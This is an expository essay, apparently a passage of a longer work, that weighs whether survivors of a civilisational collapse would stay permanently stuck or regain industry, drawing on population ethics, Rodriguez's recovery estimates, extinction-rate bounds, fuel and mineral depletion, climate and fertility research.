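Perfectionists, who value excellence in art, science or politics for its own sake, tend to judge a stuck civilisation more harshly. If only the highest achievements count, and the survivors never surpass ours, their history adds nothing. Thomas Hurka argues that what counts is closer to the average level of achievement. Mogensen illustrates the idea with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now*. By that standard, hundreds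 of thousands of years of undistinguished farming would make human history worse than if it had ended with us. Hurka also thinks that repeating an achievement is worth less than doing it first, so even a recovering civilisation would add little value by reinventing the steam engine.

### Whether a future without progress is acceptable

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why we could not accept the traditional human condition for more than 10,000 years. In that future, nobody would build artificial general intelligence or greatly extend the human lifespan, and everyone would die within about a century of birth. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought it suboptimal or undesirable. In January 2024 H.F. added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, which leaves open whether it would be acceptable.

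The future in the post is a plateau with modern medicine, so it is much more comfortable than a stuck civilisation. If being stuck is bad because half the children die, the plateau avoids that problem, but it is just as bad if the problem is that nobody ever reaches the stars.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to the second complaint. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an outlook that combines the total view, an overriding concern for the far future, and transhumanism, the belief that exploring ways of living beyond the human is valuable. Under the field's definitions, both near-term extinction in a nuclear war and a billion sustainable, equitable years without major technological progress count as existential catastrophes. They think many people would find it unintuitive to equate the two.

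Cremer and Kemp also give evidence that the outlook is unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and the total view is only one form of it. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be true, but think it is risky to rely on a single view when so much is uncertain.

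Defenders could reply that putting two events in one category does not make them equally bad. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's definition, but it doesn't help with Arepo's scale, which assigns each future a full unit of extinction. Cremer and Kemp also argue that obligations between generations may explain why people with many different moral views should fear extinction, but do not show that nearly all value lies in the far future. The non-welfare arguments support this point, since someone can care a great deal that people survive and very little whether they expand.

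### Counting the animals

All the figures so far leave out animals, and including them can favour either outcome. Suppose that each life in the stuck civilisation prevents 20 wild animals from existing, because farms replace forest, and that each animal's life would have scored 1. The farmers would add 100 million units a year but prevent 200 million, so extinction would be better on the total view. If each animal's life would have scored −1, the farmers would be preventing suffering, and the stuck civilisation would be worth three times as much as when animals were left out.

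Mogensen reviews reasons to think that many wild lives are bad, including that many species produce enormous numbers of offspring, almost all of which die young. He considers these arguments far from conclusive. Recovery could also bring back intensive farming, and the United States alone raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. But only a technological civilisation could protect other species when the Sun brightens in about a billion years, which would be a great benefit if their lives are good and a great harm if they are not.

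### When we are unsure which view is right

One way to decide under moral uncertainty is to weight the stakes under each view by our confidence in that view. Mogensen reports a result from the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors about this method. Someone with confidence p in the total view, and 1 − p in a view with critical level c, will mostly act as if the critical level were (1 − p)c. If c is 30 and the two views are equally likely, the effective level is 15. Stuck lives at 10 then make the world slightly worse, so extinction is preferable. If confidence in the total view rises above two-thirds, the effective level falls below 10 and being stuck is preferable. Ordinary uncertainty between the two views is therefore enough to leave open whether being stuck is better or worse than extinction.

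The comparison between recovering and staying stuck is less sensitive to the effective level. At a level of 15, each recovered life still contributes 85. Being fairly sure that only present people count also makes little difference, because on that view the two outcomes are equally good. Someone who gave the total view just a 10% chance would still have to treat recovery as far better, since the other view gives them no reason to prefer staying stuck.

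That may seem to give too much power to whichever view involves the largest numbers. Greaves and Ord have shown that critical-level views similarly dominate average views as the population grows. Mogensen replies that this assumes a fixed exchange rate between the views. MacAskill and his co-authors favour a method that gives equally credible views equal influence on each choice, which would prevent this dominance.

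Large numbers can also count against recovery. Suppose we are 90% confident that suffering and happiness deserve equal weight, and give a 10% chance to the view that suffering counts a hundred times as much. If both views value happiness equally, the average weight on suffering is 10.9, well above the 6 at which recovery becomes worse than extinction. So the claim that a permanently stuck civilisation is far worse than recovery holds on more moral views than the claim that it is as bad as extinction. But the first claim still requires us to see some value in creating additional happy people and to give very little credence to extreme views about suffering.

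## The case that survivors would eventually recover

How worrying the trap argument is depends on how likely survivors are to stay stuck. The optimist on LessWrong thought it very unlikely. Survivors may have a billion years to recover before the biosphere dies, about 90,000 times the 11,000 years since Göbekli Tepe was built. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left about 8 million survivors.

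Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, tried to work out such a figure in a draft she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. She posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for a very long time. MacAskill gave guidance on her wider project, so his estimate is not independent of hers.

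### Surviving the first decades

In another work, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez judges extinction fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died. She thinks humanity would be exceedingly unlikely to die out within a generation if half the world's population died but the climate and infrastructure escaped damage. Even if every modern system then failed, she expects tens of millions of people to survive by farming, hunting and gathering. She still thinks extinction very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed.

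Survivors could live on leftover supplies at first. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. The fewer people survive, the longer it lasts. She told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that existing food stocks would last a few weeks at most if half the population died and the survivors shared the food equally, but would last for years if 99% died.

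People also need to know how to feed themselves where they are. The more than a hundred explorers on the Franklin expedition were trained and well supplied, yet they slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them would still be on land they know how to farm.

She is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in many scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 groups die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, though she finds it implausible that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

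This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought in one valley affects a minority of groups, but a nuclear winter or a new pathogen might affect most of them. If there is a 5% chance that some shared cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could reliably repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. But she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, because droughts, storms and failed harvests could wipe out so small a population.

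She also expects the population to rebound quickly. At the 1960s peak growth rate of about 2.2% a year, a population grows tenfold in roughly a century. She told Wiblin and Harris that a farming population might take 240 years, which implies growth of almost 1% a year. This seems too fast as a historical average. The world population grew from perhaps 5 million when farming began to 600 million in 1700, about 0.04% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes more than 5,000 years. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland would probably multiply faster than that, but their growth might not come close to 1% a year.

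Modern disasters give some reason to think survivors would recover. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about a third of the people there and damaged or destroyed about 90% of the city's buildings, yet some trains were running again within two days. The parallel is weak, though, because survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help, while Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan.

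### Whether industry would return

To estimate the chance of recovery, Rodriguez assumes that survivors lose farming as well as industry and end up as hunter-gatherers. They would then have to go through both the agricultural and industrial revolutions again.

People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, within about 5,000 years of one another, after 200,000 years or more without it, so something had presumably been holding them back. The leading explanation is that crops needed the stable, mild climate that followed the last glacial period, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez therefore expects survivors to be farming again within years, as long as the climate allows it. They would have an advantage over the first farmers, because vaults around the world hold seeds of domesticated crops.

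Industrialisation has begun independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, but this is weaker evidence that it is rare than it may seem. By then trade connected so much of the world that other countries could copy British methods, so we would probably have seen only one independent industrial revolution even if several regions had been close to having their own.

Some historians think earlier societies came close to industrialising. Around the first century, the Roman Empire had a growing population, rising coal production, extensive trade and property rights. Eric Jones argues that China began to industrialise under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127). Farm output grew faster than the population, iron production soared, and people built blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. That growth stalled in the thirteenth century.

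Rodriguez finds no agreement about why Rome and China did not industrialise. Some scholars think industry needed only a growing population with money to spend on consumer goods, so Rome and China were unlucky. Others think it also needed abundant natural resources, which extractive empires could obtain. Still others add institutions and a culture that rewarded invention. According to one version of this last view, the Black Death made labour scarce and wages high, so it paid to replace British workers with machines that ran on cheap energy. But Gregory Clark found that the economic gains from the plague had disappeared within a century, and Frey points out that the plague struck other European countries without making them industrialise.

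To be cautious, Rodriguez assumes that Britain's circumstances really were special. That still leaves open whether such circumstances come along every few thousand years or every few million. She models the wait with an exponential distribution, in which the chance of industrialising is the same every year, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance that it ends within t years is

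1 − e^(−t/m)

Her best guess for m is 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. In 90% of cases the wait would then be between about 500 and 30,000 years. (She says she chose the figure so that half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by the time ours did. Strictly, that requires an average of about 14,400 years, but the difference hardly affects her result.)

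In her pessimistic case, only 10% of re-run histories would have industrialised as early as ours did. If t is 10,000 years and the chance is 0.1, the average wait is about 95,000 years, though her estimate is 90,000.

### What survivors would inherit

These waits assume that survivors start with no more than the first farmers had. Rodriguez then guesses how much faster or slower they would progress because of what we leave behind.

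| What differs the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90, so she concludes that recovery would be about 3 to 90 times as fast. That would cut the average wait from 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700 in her best-guess case, and from 90,000 years to between 1,000 and 33,000 in her pessimistic one.

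In her figure for resources and equipment, she weighs the fuel and ores we have already used up against the objects we would leave behind. Those objects could save survivors a great deal of time. The first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries of refinement, but survivors who scavenged one good lead screw could use it to cut many more. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators out of car alternators.

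Her case that knowledge would survive rests mostly on books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have extremely dry regions, where books can last for centuries, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Ruins alone might not teach survivors enough. People largely lost the ability to build with concrete and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time.

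Practical skills are harder to preserve. Most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher, and a small group may not contain a pupil talented enough to equal or surpass the teacher, so a skill can decay over generations. Rodriguez gives the example of islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. She expects a growing population to reverse such declines. Until then, the books and the ability to read them would have to survive.

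Knowledge would also help the population grow. Even without industry, people who understood germs could boil their water, dig latrines away from it and treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water. Rodriguez thinks hostility to technology would slow recovery only slightly, since it would prevent recovery only if every group of survivors rejected technology and kept rejecting it.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and she calls that estimate very speculative. She argues that many of our norms have lasted for centuries, and that people could have got through the Middle Ages much more quickly if they had applied the scientific method. But she also assumes that survivors fall back to hunting and gathering. Nomadic bands would have little use for institutions such as patent law, and it is unclear why their descendants would remember them. Without any benefit from institutions,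 the other factors multiply to a speed-up of between 0.54 and 9. At the low end, recovery would take almost twice as long as industrialisation did the first time.

### The race against natural extinction

A stuck civilisation would have no defence against many natural hazards, so Rodriguez asks whether it would recover before one of them destroyed it. Suppose recovery takes R years on average, natural extinction takes T years on average, and neither becomes more or less likely as time passes. The chance that recovery comes first is then

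T ÷ (T + R)

She sets T at 870,000 years. If recovery takes 100 years, the chance is 99.99%. For the bottom of her range, she seems to divide 90,000 by three to get a recovery time of 30,000 years, which gives 97%. Her slowest estimate, 33,000 years, gives about 96%.

These odds don't depend much on the speculative speed-up. If survivors gained no advantage from what we left behind, and industrialisation took 90,000 years on average, the chance of recovery would be 870 ÷ (870 + 90), or about 91%. If institutions made no difference and every other figure in the table were at its lowest, recovery would take about 165,000 years and the chance would be 84%.

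The rate of natural extinction matters more. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates it from how long humans have already survived. At an annual extinction risk of one in 870,000, the genus *Homo* would have had about a 10% chance of surviving its 2 million years so far. Higher rates would make its survival even less likely, so the paper treats this figure as a likely upper bound.

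*Homo sapiens* alone has survived for at least 200,000 years, and the same test then gives an upper bound on the extinction rate of one in 87,000 per year. Rejecting a rate only if it would give our species less than about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long raises the bound to one in 14,000 per year. The chance of recovery varies enormously across these rates.

| Average time to recover | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
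|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 years | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| 90,000 years | 13% | 49% | 91% |
| 300,000 years | 4% | 22% | 74% |

The bottom row is roughly what would happen if survivors had to repeat everything since our species appeared, including the long wait for farming.

There are good reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Several estimates of the extinction rate for mammals in general are lower still. One in 870,000 is also an upper bound, so the true rate could be well below it.

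Only a species that has survived can study its own record, which could make the record look reassuring however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias and found that it is usually small. If a typical species lasted only a thousand years, the few that became capable of science would mostly have done so very quickly, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A long record like ours would mislead us badly only if it were almost impossible for scientists to appear early.

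A more serious worry is that the survivors of a collapse could face risks our ancestors never did, such as a severely altered climate or an engineered pathogen that had become established in animals. Like our ancestors for most of the record, they would be few and have only simple tools. But the bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, so it does not cover these.

The risk would also be highest in the early years, when the population was smallest, whereas the formula keeps it constant. If survivors had a 90% chance of getting through the first few decades and a 96% chance of recovering after that, their overall chance of recovery would be about 86%.

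### How much time the Earth allows

The billion years in the optimist's argument matter much less than the rate of natural extinction. If that rate were at its upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, a civilisation without defences would last, on average, less than a thousandth of the billion years. At that rate, if survivors needed a million years on average to recover, which the optimist thought unlikely, they would have only a 47% chance of recovering before they died out.

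That chance would be much better if the true extinction rate were far below the ceiling. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that flood basalts, enormous lava flows that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years and might conceivably threaten humanity. If they were the only natural hazard that could kill everyone, and one did so every 20 million years, even survivors who needed a million years to recover would have about a 95% chance of lasting that long.

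Estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable have changed a good deal. As the Sun brightens and the planet warms, rocks weather faster and remove carbon dioxide from the air, until too little is left for plants to live. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) uses a figure of 0.9 billion years until plant life ends. Mammals and birds would be among the first animals to disappear because they need a lot of oxygen.

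More recent work suggests that plants have longer. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that weathering may depend only weakly on temperature, in which case land plants could last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before the heat killed them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found less warming than simpler models had predicted. They estimate that carbon dioxide would fall below the usual minimum for plants after 1.35 billion years, or after 1.84 billion if some species could survive on a tenth of that minimum. If carbon dioxide stayed at today's level, heat would kill the last land plants after 1.87 billion years.

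But people would probably struggle long before the last plants died. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with today's carbon dioxide, the average surface temperature rises from about 15°C now to 28°C in a billion years and 36°C in 1.5 billion. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) still gives about a billion years before the Earth leaves the Sun's habitable zone. It hardly matters for recovery which estimate is right, because even the 600 million years that Arepo assumed is nearly 700 times as long as a defenceless civilisation would last on average at the ceiling rate.

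### Bad luck and missing inputs

A single industrial revolution is consistent with a huge range of average times from the start of farming to industrialisation. If the average were a million years, our ancestors would have had only about a 1% chance of industrialising within 10,000 years of taking up farming. Their success doesn't rule out such a long average, because people in an industrial society will always find an industrial revolution in their past, however unlikely it was.

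Our early industrialisation is some evidence against extremely long average waits. If industrialisation took a million years on average and natural extinction took 870,000, only about 2% of the societies that industrialised would have done so within 10,000 years. It is much weaker evidence against Rodriguez's pessimistic average of 90,000 years, for which the figure is about 12%.

All of these calculations treat a failure to industrialise as bad luck, so that people who keep trying for long enough will eventually succeed. More time doesn't help if they lack something essential, such as fuel they can reach, unless it comes back with time, as a mild climate might. Rodriguez accepts that there may be resource constraints she doesn't know about, and essential skills that nobody could relearn from books. If w is the chance that recovery is impossible for some such reason, the chance of recovery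 becomes

(1 − w) × T ÷ (T + R)

Suppose w is 20% and T is 870,000 years. If recovery takes 33,000 years when it is possible, the overall chance of recovery is 77%. Cutting the recovery time to 100 years raises that chance only to 80%. MacAskill's estimate of well over 95% requires w to be well below 5%, and the top of Rodriguez's range requires w to be practically zero.

The people in a stuck civilisation would learn more about whether recovery was possible as time went on. Suppose they began 90% confident that it was possible, and thought that if so it would take 10,000 years on average. If they were still stuck after 50,000 years, they should be about 94% confident that it was impossible.

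## The case that recovery could fail for good

Survivors who lack something they need to rebuild are permanently stuck only if they can't find it anywhere on Earth, have no substitute for it, and die out before it comes back. People who doubt that humanity would recover have suggested that survivors might lack fuel, minerals, a climate that suits farming, or enough people.

### Fuel

In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that humanity would get only one attempt at advanced technology, and that no other species would take over if humans failed. He believed that we had used up, or soon would, the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores that any species would need to get there from primitive conditions. However competent the species, there would be "one chance, and one chance only", and he expected the same in every other planetary system. If he was right, the billion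 years that the optimist on LessWrong relied on would not help, because new coal takes millions of years to form and a defenceless civilisation would probably not last that long.

Hoyle's passage doesn't explain why a lack of coal would block every route to industry rather than just the one we took. The sceptic's remark about steam engines suggests a reason, which is that each step has to pay for itself. Suppose an early engine did £100 worth of pumping a year and burned coal that cost £50 at the pithead, plus £50 for every ten miles it was carted. The engine would break even ten miles from the mine and lose money anywhere further away. A later engine that burned a quarter as much coal would at least break even up to seventy miles away, but perhaps nobody would develop it without first earning money from the wasteful one.

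Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asks whether anyone would get to test wasteful prototype steam engines without easily mined coal, and whether a society that had never practised on steam engines could learn enough metallurgy and mechanics to build an internal combustion engine. But survivors would know that efficient engines were possible, and might have drawings or wrecks to copy, so they could aim straight for an engine economical to run seventy miles from the mine. They would still have to learn to cut a cylinder accurately, which they couldn't do from a drawing alone.

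Some easily mined coal also remains. Rodriguez points out that North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double what Great Britain produced in 1850. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the miners use enormous machines to strip away the rock above the coal. The mine is also in Wyoming, far from the sea, whereas much of Britain's early coal travelled by ship. And annual output doesn't measure how much coal will be left.

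Standard estimates put the coal worth mining with modern equipment at roughly a trillion tonnes. If survivors could reach 1% of that with hand tools, they would have 10 billion tonnes, enough for 200 years at Britain's 1850 rate. But the world now mines more than 8 billion tonnes a year and tends to take the easiest seams first, so that 1% could be gone long before the rest. Survivors would probably find plenty of coal they could reach if the collapse came this decade, but they might not if it came in 2150.

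Without coal, a recovering civilisation would need another source of intense heat. Dartnell notes that it is difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace by concentrating sunlight, and that the method depends on the local climate, so industry has few good options besides burning things. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and is renewable. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, cites Brazil as evidence that charcoal could replace coal, and some Brazilian ironworks still smelt with it.

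Replacing coal with charcoal would take a lot of land. A tonne of coal gives about as much heat as a tonne and a half of dry wood, and a hectare of managed woodland might yield three tonnes of dry wood a year. On those figures, replacing the coal Britain used in 1850 would take 25 million hectares of woodland, more than the area of Great Britain, and turning the wood into charcoal would waste perhaps half its heat. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, so a small population would not run out of wood, but it would have to gather its fuel from a huge area, whereas a coal town could get it from a few pits. A charcoal economy could therefore make useful amounts of iron but could still struggle to supply a city full of factories.

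Survivors could generate electricity from rivers without building a steam engine. Rivers deliver a lot of energy to one place, and Rodriguez explains that a generator is essentially a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year, and water turbines do better. The world's dams now generate a little over 4 trillion kilowatt hours a year. If 300 million people rebuilt that capacity, each would have about 14,000 kilowatt hours a year, roughly a third of the average European's total energy use, which Rodriguez puts at 40,000.

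Nobody has industrialised like this, though. Brazil's ironworks use lorries and machinery from a world that runs on fossil fuels, so they show that charcoal can smelt iron, but not that a society could build an industrial economy on it from scratch. Dartnell concludes it would be difficult. When MacAskill recommended the essay in August 2022, he said it was the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of. Dartnell also supervised Rodriguez's draft, so their views are not independent. MacAskill's own confidence in recovery falls from 95% or more to below 90% if we use up the easily reached fossil fuels, which at least doubles the chance of failure but still leaves recovery very likely.

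### Metals and phosphorus

Hoyle's worry about ores is less serious than his worry about fuel, because using metal doesn't destroy it. The copper ore mined today usually contains less than 1% copper, while the wiring in an abandoned building is nearly pure copper. Survivors could melt down scrap instead of smelting metal from rock as our ancestors had to. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap in the 1980s, and others have since done the same.

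This windfall would not last for ever. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects would survive for thousands of years, and reinforced concrete for several hundred. A society that recovered within a few centuries could therefore scavenge most of what it needed, but one that took 33,000 years, the longest time in her range, would find little usable steel. It would still have iron, since iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust and rust is chemically similar to the main iron ores.

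Scarcer metals are more of a problem because people scatter them. Tom Murphy, a physicist who expects modern civilisation to wind down mostly within about a century, argues in *The Ball Comes to Rest*, on the blog Do the Math, that ore grades have fallen dramatically and that recycling can stretch the supply, but not by orders of magnitude. How long the supply lasts depends on how much metal people lose each time they rework it. If they rework it every 50 years and lose 10% each time, about 35% remains after 500 years and 1.5% after 2,000. If they lose only 1% each time, two-thirds remains after 2,000 years and 2% after about 20,000.

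A careful society could live off our copper for a very long time, especially since it would need far less than we do. Once the copper ran out, people would have to work low-grade ores, which takes a lot of energy. A metal shortage is therefore most likely to be permanent if survivors also lack fuel.

We have also depleted some of the raw materials of chemistry. According to Rodriguez, most of the sulphur in easily accessible volcanic deposits has gone. Survivors would need sulphur to make sulphuric acid. They could get it by roasting pyrite (fool's gold), which is common, but this takes much better chemistry.

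Phosphorus would be the hardest nutrient for farmers to replace, because so much of it washes off fields into rivers and eventually the sea. Rodriguez thinks enough remains in the ground that it would not meaningfully limit farming for several centuries. Recovery could take thousands of years, but a much smaller population would also use phosphorus far more slowly. People also farmed for millennia without mining phosphate. Rodriguez expects that with crushed bones, manure, crop rotation and better tools, one farm worker could support five other people. A lack of mined phosphate would therefore limit how many people the land could feed, but many of them could still do work other than farming.

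### A climate that makes farming harder

Rodriguez thinks the extreme warming that made her more pessimistic would keep temperatures above current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming became possible only because the climate turned mild and stable, people might lose it in a harsh, unstable one.

Even this barrier would eventually lift. If farming is impossible for H years, and natural extinction takes T years on average, the chance that humanity lasts until the climate improves is

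e^(−H/T)

Suppose H is 300,000 years. At an extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, people would have a 71% chance of lasting that long. They would then have to start again with none of our books or tools, and if that took another 90,000 years on average, their overall chance of recovery would be about 64%. At a risk of one in 87,000 a year, they would have a 3% chance of surviving until the climate improved. Whether the warming leaves humanity permanently stuck therefore depends as much on the natural extinction risk as on how long the heat lasts.

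The calculation assumes that nobody can farm anywhere, whereas Rodriguez says only that farming could become much more difficult, and that humanity might stagnate for millennia as a result. People already grow crops in a wide range of climates, and some land that is now too cold would become usable, although much of it has poor soil. A hot but steady climate might also suit farmers better than the erratic conditions of the last glacial period.

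Extreme warming and a shortage of coal would tend to go together, because the hottest futures are the ones in which we burn the most fossil fuel. Multiplying their separate probabilities, as if they were independent, would understate the chance that survivors faced both.

### Too few births

The human population could become small without any catastrophe. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, point out that a population shrinks if women have fewer than about 2.05 children on average, and that two-thirds of people already live in countries with fertility below that level. They follow the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on 1.66 children per woman, the American figure for 2020.

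At that rate, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last. Annual births fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350, and fewer than 30 billion births remain, compared with about 120 billion so far. Any fertility rate between 1.0 and 1.8 leaves a similar total, between 20 and 30 billion. Geruso and Spears worry that humanity would become so small that a later disaster could wipe it out, or too small to sustain a complex economy. They don't expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child.

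They suggest 10 million births a year as an arbitrary marker of danger. The stuck civilisation of 300 million described earlier has that birth rate, but if people lived to 75, the population would be 750 million. The world had about that many people on the eve of Britain's industrial revolution, so it is hard to see why that birth rate alone would prevent another one.

Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance that global fertility will stay below replacement until 2300. They add that no population whose fertility fell this low has since sustained a rate high enough to prevent decline. A critic in *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper* objects that they expect a very recent phenomenon to last many times longer than it has so far, and that land and housing would become cheaper as the population fell. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*,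 complains that in their later book they dismiss the possibility that future generations will want different things. Geruso and Spears could reply that low fertility has to last only a few centuries to do harm.

Permanently low fertility could not keep a civilisation stuck for hundreds of thousands of years, because it leads to extinction. If a population of 300 million shrank by a fifth with each generation, only about 1,000 people would remain after 1,700 years. A stuck civilisation can be long-lived only if births return to about the replacement rate.

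### Whether numbers would rebound after a catastrophe

Many people assume that survivors would multiply until they had replaced everyone who died. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this in three models of how people decide how many children to have. In their paper, "recovery" means that the population returns to the size it would otherwise have been, not that survivors regain technology.

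In the first model, social norms about family size determine fertility. A disaster that kills half the population doesn't change those norms, so the population stays half as large as it would have been until the norms change.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Deaths leave more land for each survivor, so people become richer and have more children until the population reaches the limit again. This is the only one of the three models in which the population is sure to recover from a disaster that kills people but leaves everything else intact.

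Economists studying modern fertility mostly use the third model, Barro-Becker, in which parents value both their own consumption and having children, and no fixed resource limits growth. After a disaster that kills people but spares machines and buildings, each survivor owns more and can afford more children. But the shortage of workers also raises wages, so parents lose more earnings when they spend time raising children. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard values into the model, the population partly recovered from disasters that killed fewer than 13% of people. After larger ones, it eventually fell by a greater percentage than the disaster itself had killed. They caution that this shows only that such amplification is possible.

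If a war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would not change, so couples would have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population would permanently be half the size it would otherwise have been. This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that an economy with half the workers and half the capital produces half as much. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that a smaller population might also make slower technological progress, which the calculation ignores.

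They compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction and also for the war, which kills half of those alive and halves every later generation. If governments already spend money where it saves the most current lives, someone who cares equally about all generations should favour reducing the risks with the highest ratio. Extinction would then have no special priority over the war.

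One of their examples shows how much the argument depends on the models holding indefinitely. Suppose charities save a life with bed nets for $5,000 and also give the person $40,000 of capital. In the Barro-Becker model, the world's population is then permanently larger by one part in 8 billion. With 10^24 future lives at stake, $100 spent this way would produce 275 billion extra lives, about a thousand times the estimate they cite for biosecurity. They say nobody should take the figure literally. It is so large because nothing in the model returns the population to a particular size, so even a tiny change lasts for ever.

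These results are weak evidence about whether survivors would stay stuck. Half of today's population is about 4 billion, roughly the population in 1974, when civilisation was not stuck. The Malthusian model also fits a severe collapse better than it fits the present. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists consider it largely irrelevant today because industry has made natural resources far less of a constraint. A collapse that destroyed industry would bring that constraint back, and survivors with spare farmland would have good reason to raise large families. Their numbers would then rise to whatever the land could support without modern technology, perhaps several hundred million.

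Recovery might fail if the catastrophe had also ruined the land. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie says that none of the three models implies recovery if a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. Extreme warming could lower the Malthusian limit in this way for as long as it lasted.

Survivors might also keep wanting small families. *Population after a catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at CEARCH, argues that a woman who planned to have one or two children would not suddenly want five because society had become pre-industrial. The report accepts that fertility would probably rise somewhat, because more children would die and people would lose access to contraception and pensions. If women had four surviving children each, a population of 1 billion would reach 8 billion in three generations, but at medieval growth rates this would take about 2,000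 years. Historical disasters such as the Black Death don't settle which rate is more likely, because they struck societies that had not yet switched to small families.

### High-fertility groups

Alexandrie and Eden also discuss an evolutionary reply, which they associate with work by Collins and Page. If children tend to inherit a preference for large families, whether through genes or upbringing, people with that preference will make up a growing share of each generation. Suppose that 1% of survivors belong to communities that double in size every generation, while the rest of the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. The two groups are equal in size after about five generations. By then the total population has fallen by roughly a third, but after ten generations it is ten times its starting size.

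High-fertility communities grow only if enough of their children stay. If women in these communities have four surviving children each, and half of those children leave and adopt the majority's habits, the communities only replace themselves. Arenberg and colleagues, whom Alexandrie and Eden cite for the opposing view, deny that the evidence on heritability gives us reason to think a high-fertility group must keep increasing its share of the population. Their doubt matters for forecasts of the next few centuries, but it is less relevant to a civilisation that stays stuck for hundreds of thousands of years. That would require that no community anywhere, in all that time, both has large families and keeps most of its children.

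### Whether small populations lose skills

Even a population that stopped shrinking might be too small to keep its knowledge. Kuruc (2026) argues that larger populations find and apply more solutions. Rodriguez describes how a society with too few people and too little knowledge could get caught in a food productivity trap. A society that knows little about farming can feed only a small population, which produces few new ideas. It also has no surplus, so nobody wants to risk the harvest on an experiment.

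She thinks any such trap would be temporary, because survivors could copy methods rather than invent them. But she lists several reasons she might be wrong, including that she may have underestimated the chance that survivors would fall into the trap and stay there.

Rodriguez's point about small groups losing skills comes from Joseph Henrich, who has put it in mathematical form. Suppose N pupils all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical pupil falls short by an amount a, and b measures how much the pupils vary. On average, the best pupil's skill differs from the teacher's by

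b(ln N + 0.58) − a

The group keeps the skill if this is zero or more. A harder skill has a larger ratio of a to b, so it needs more people. A ratio of 7 requires about 600 people, and a ratio of 10 requires about 12,000.

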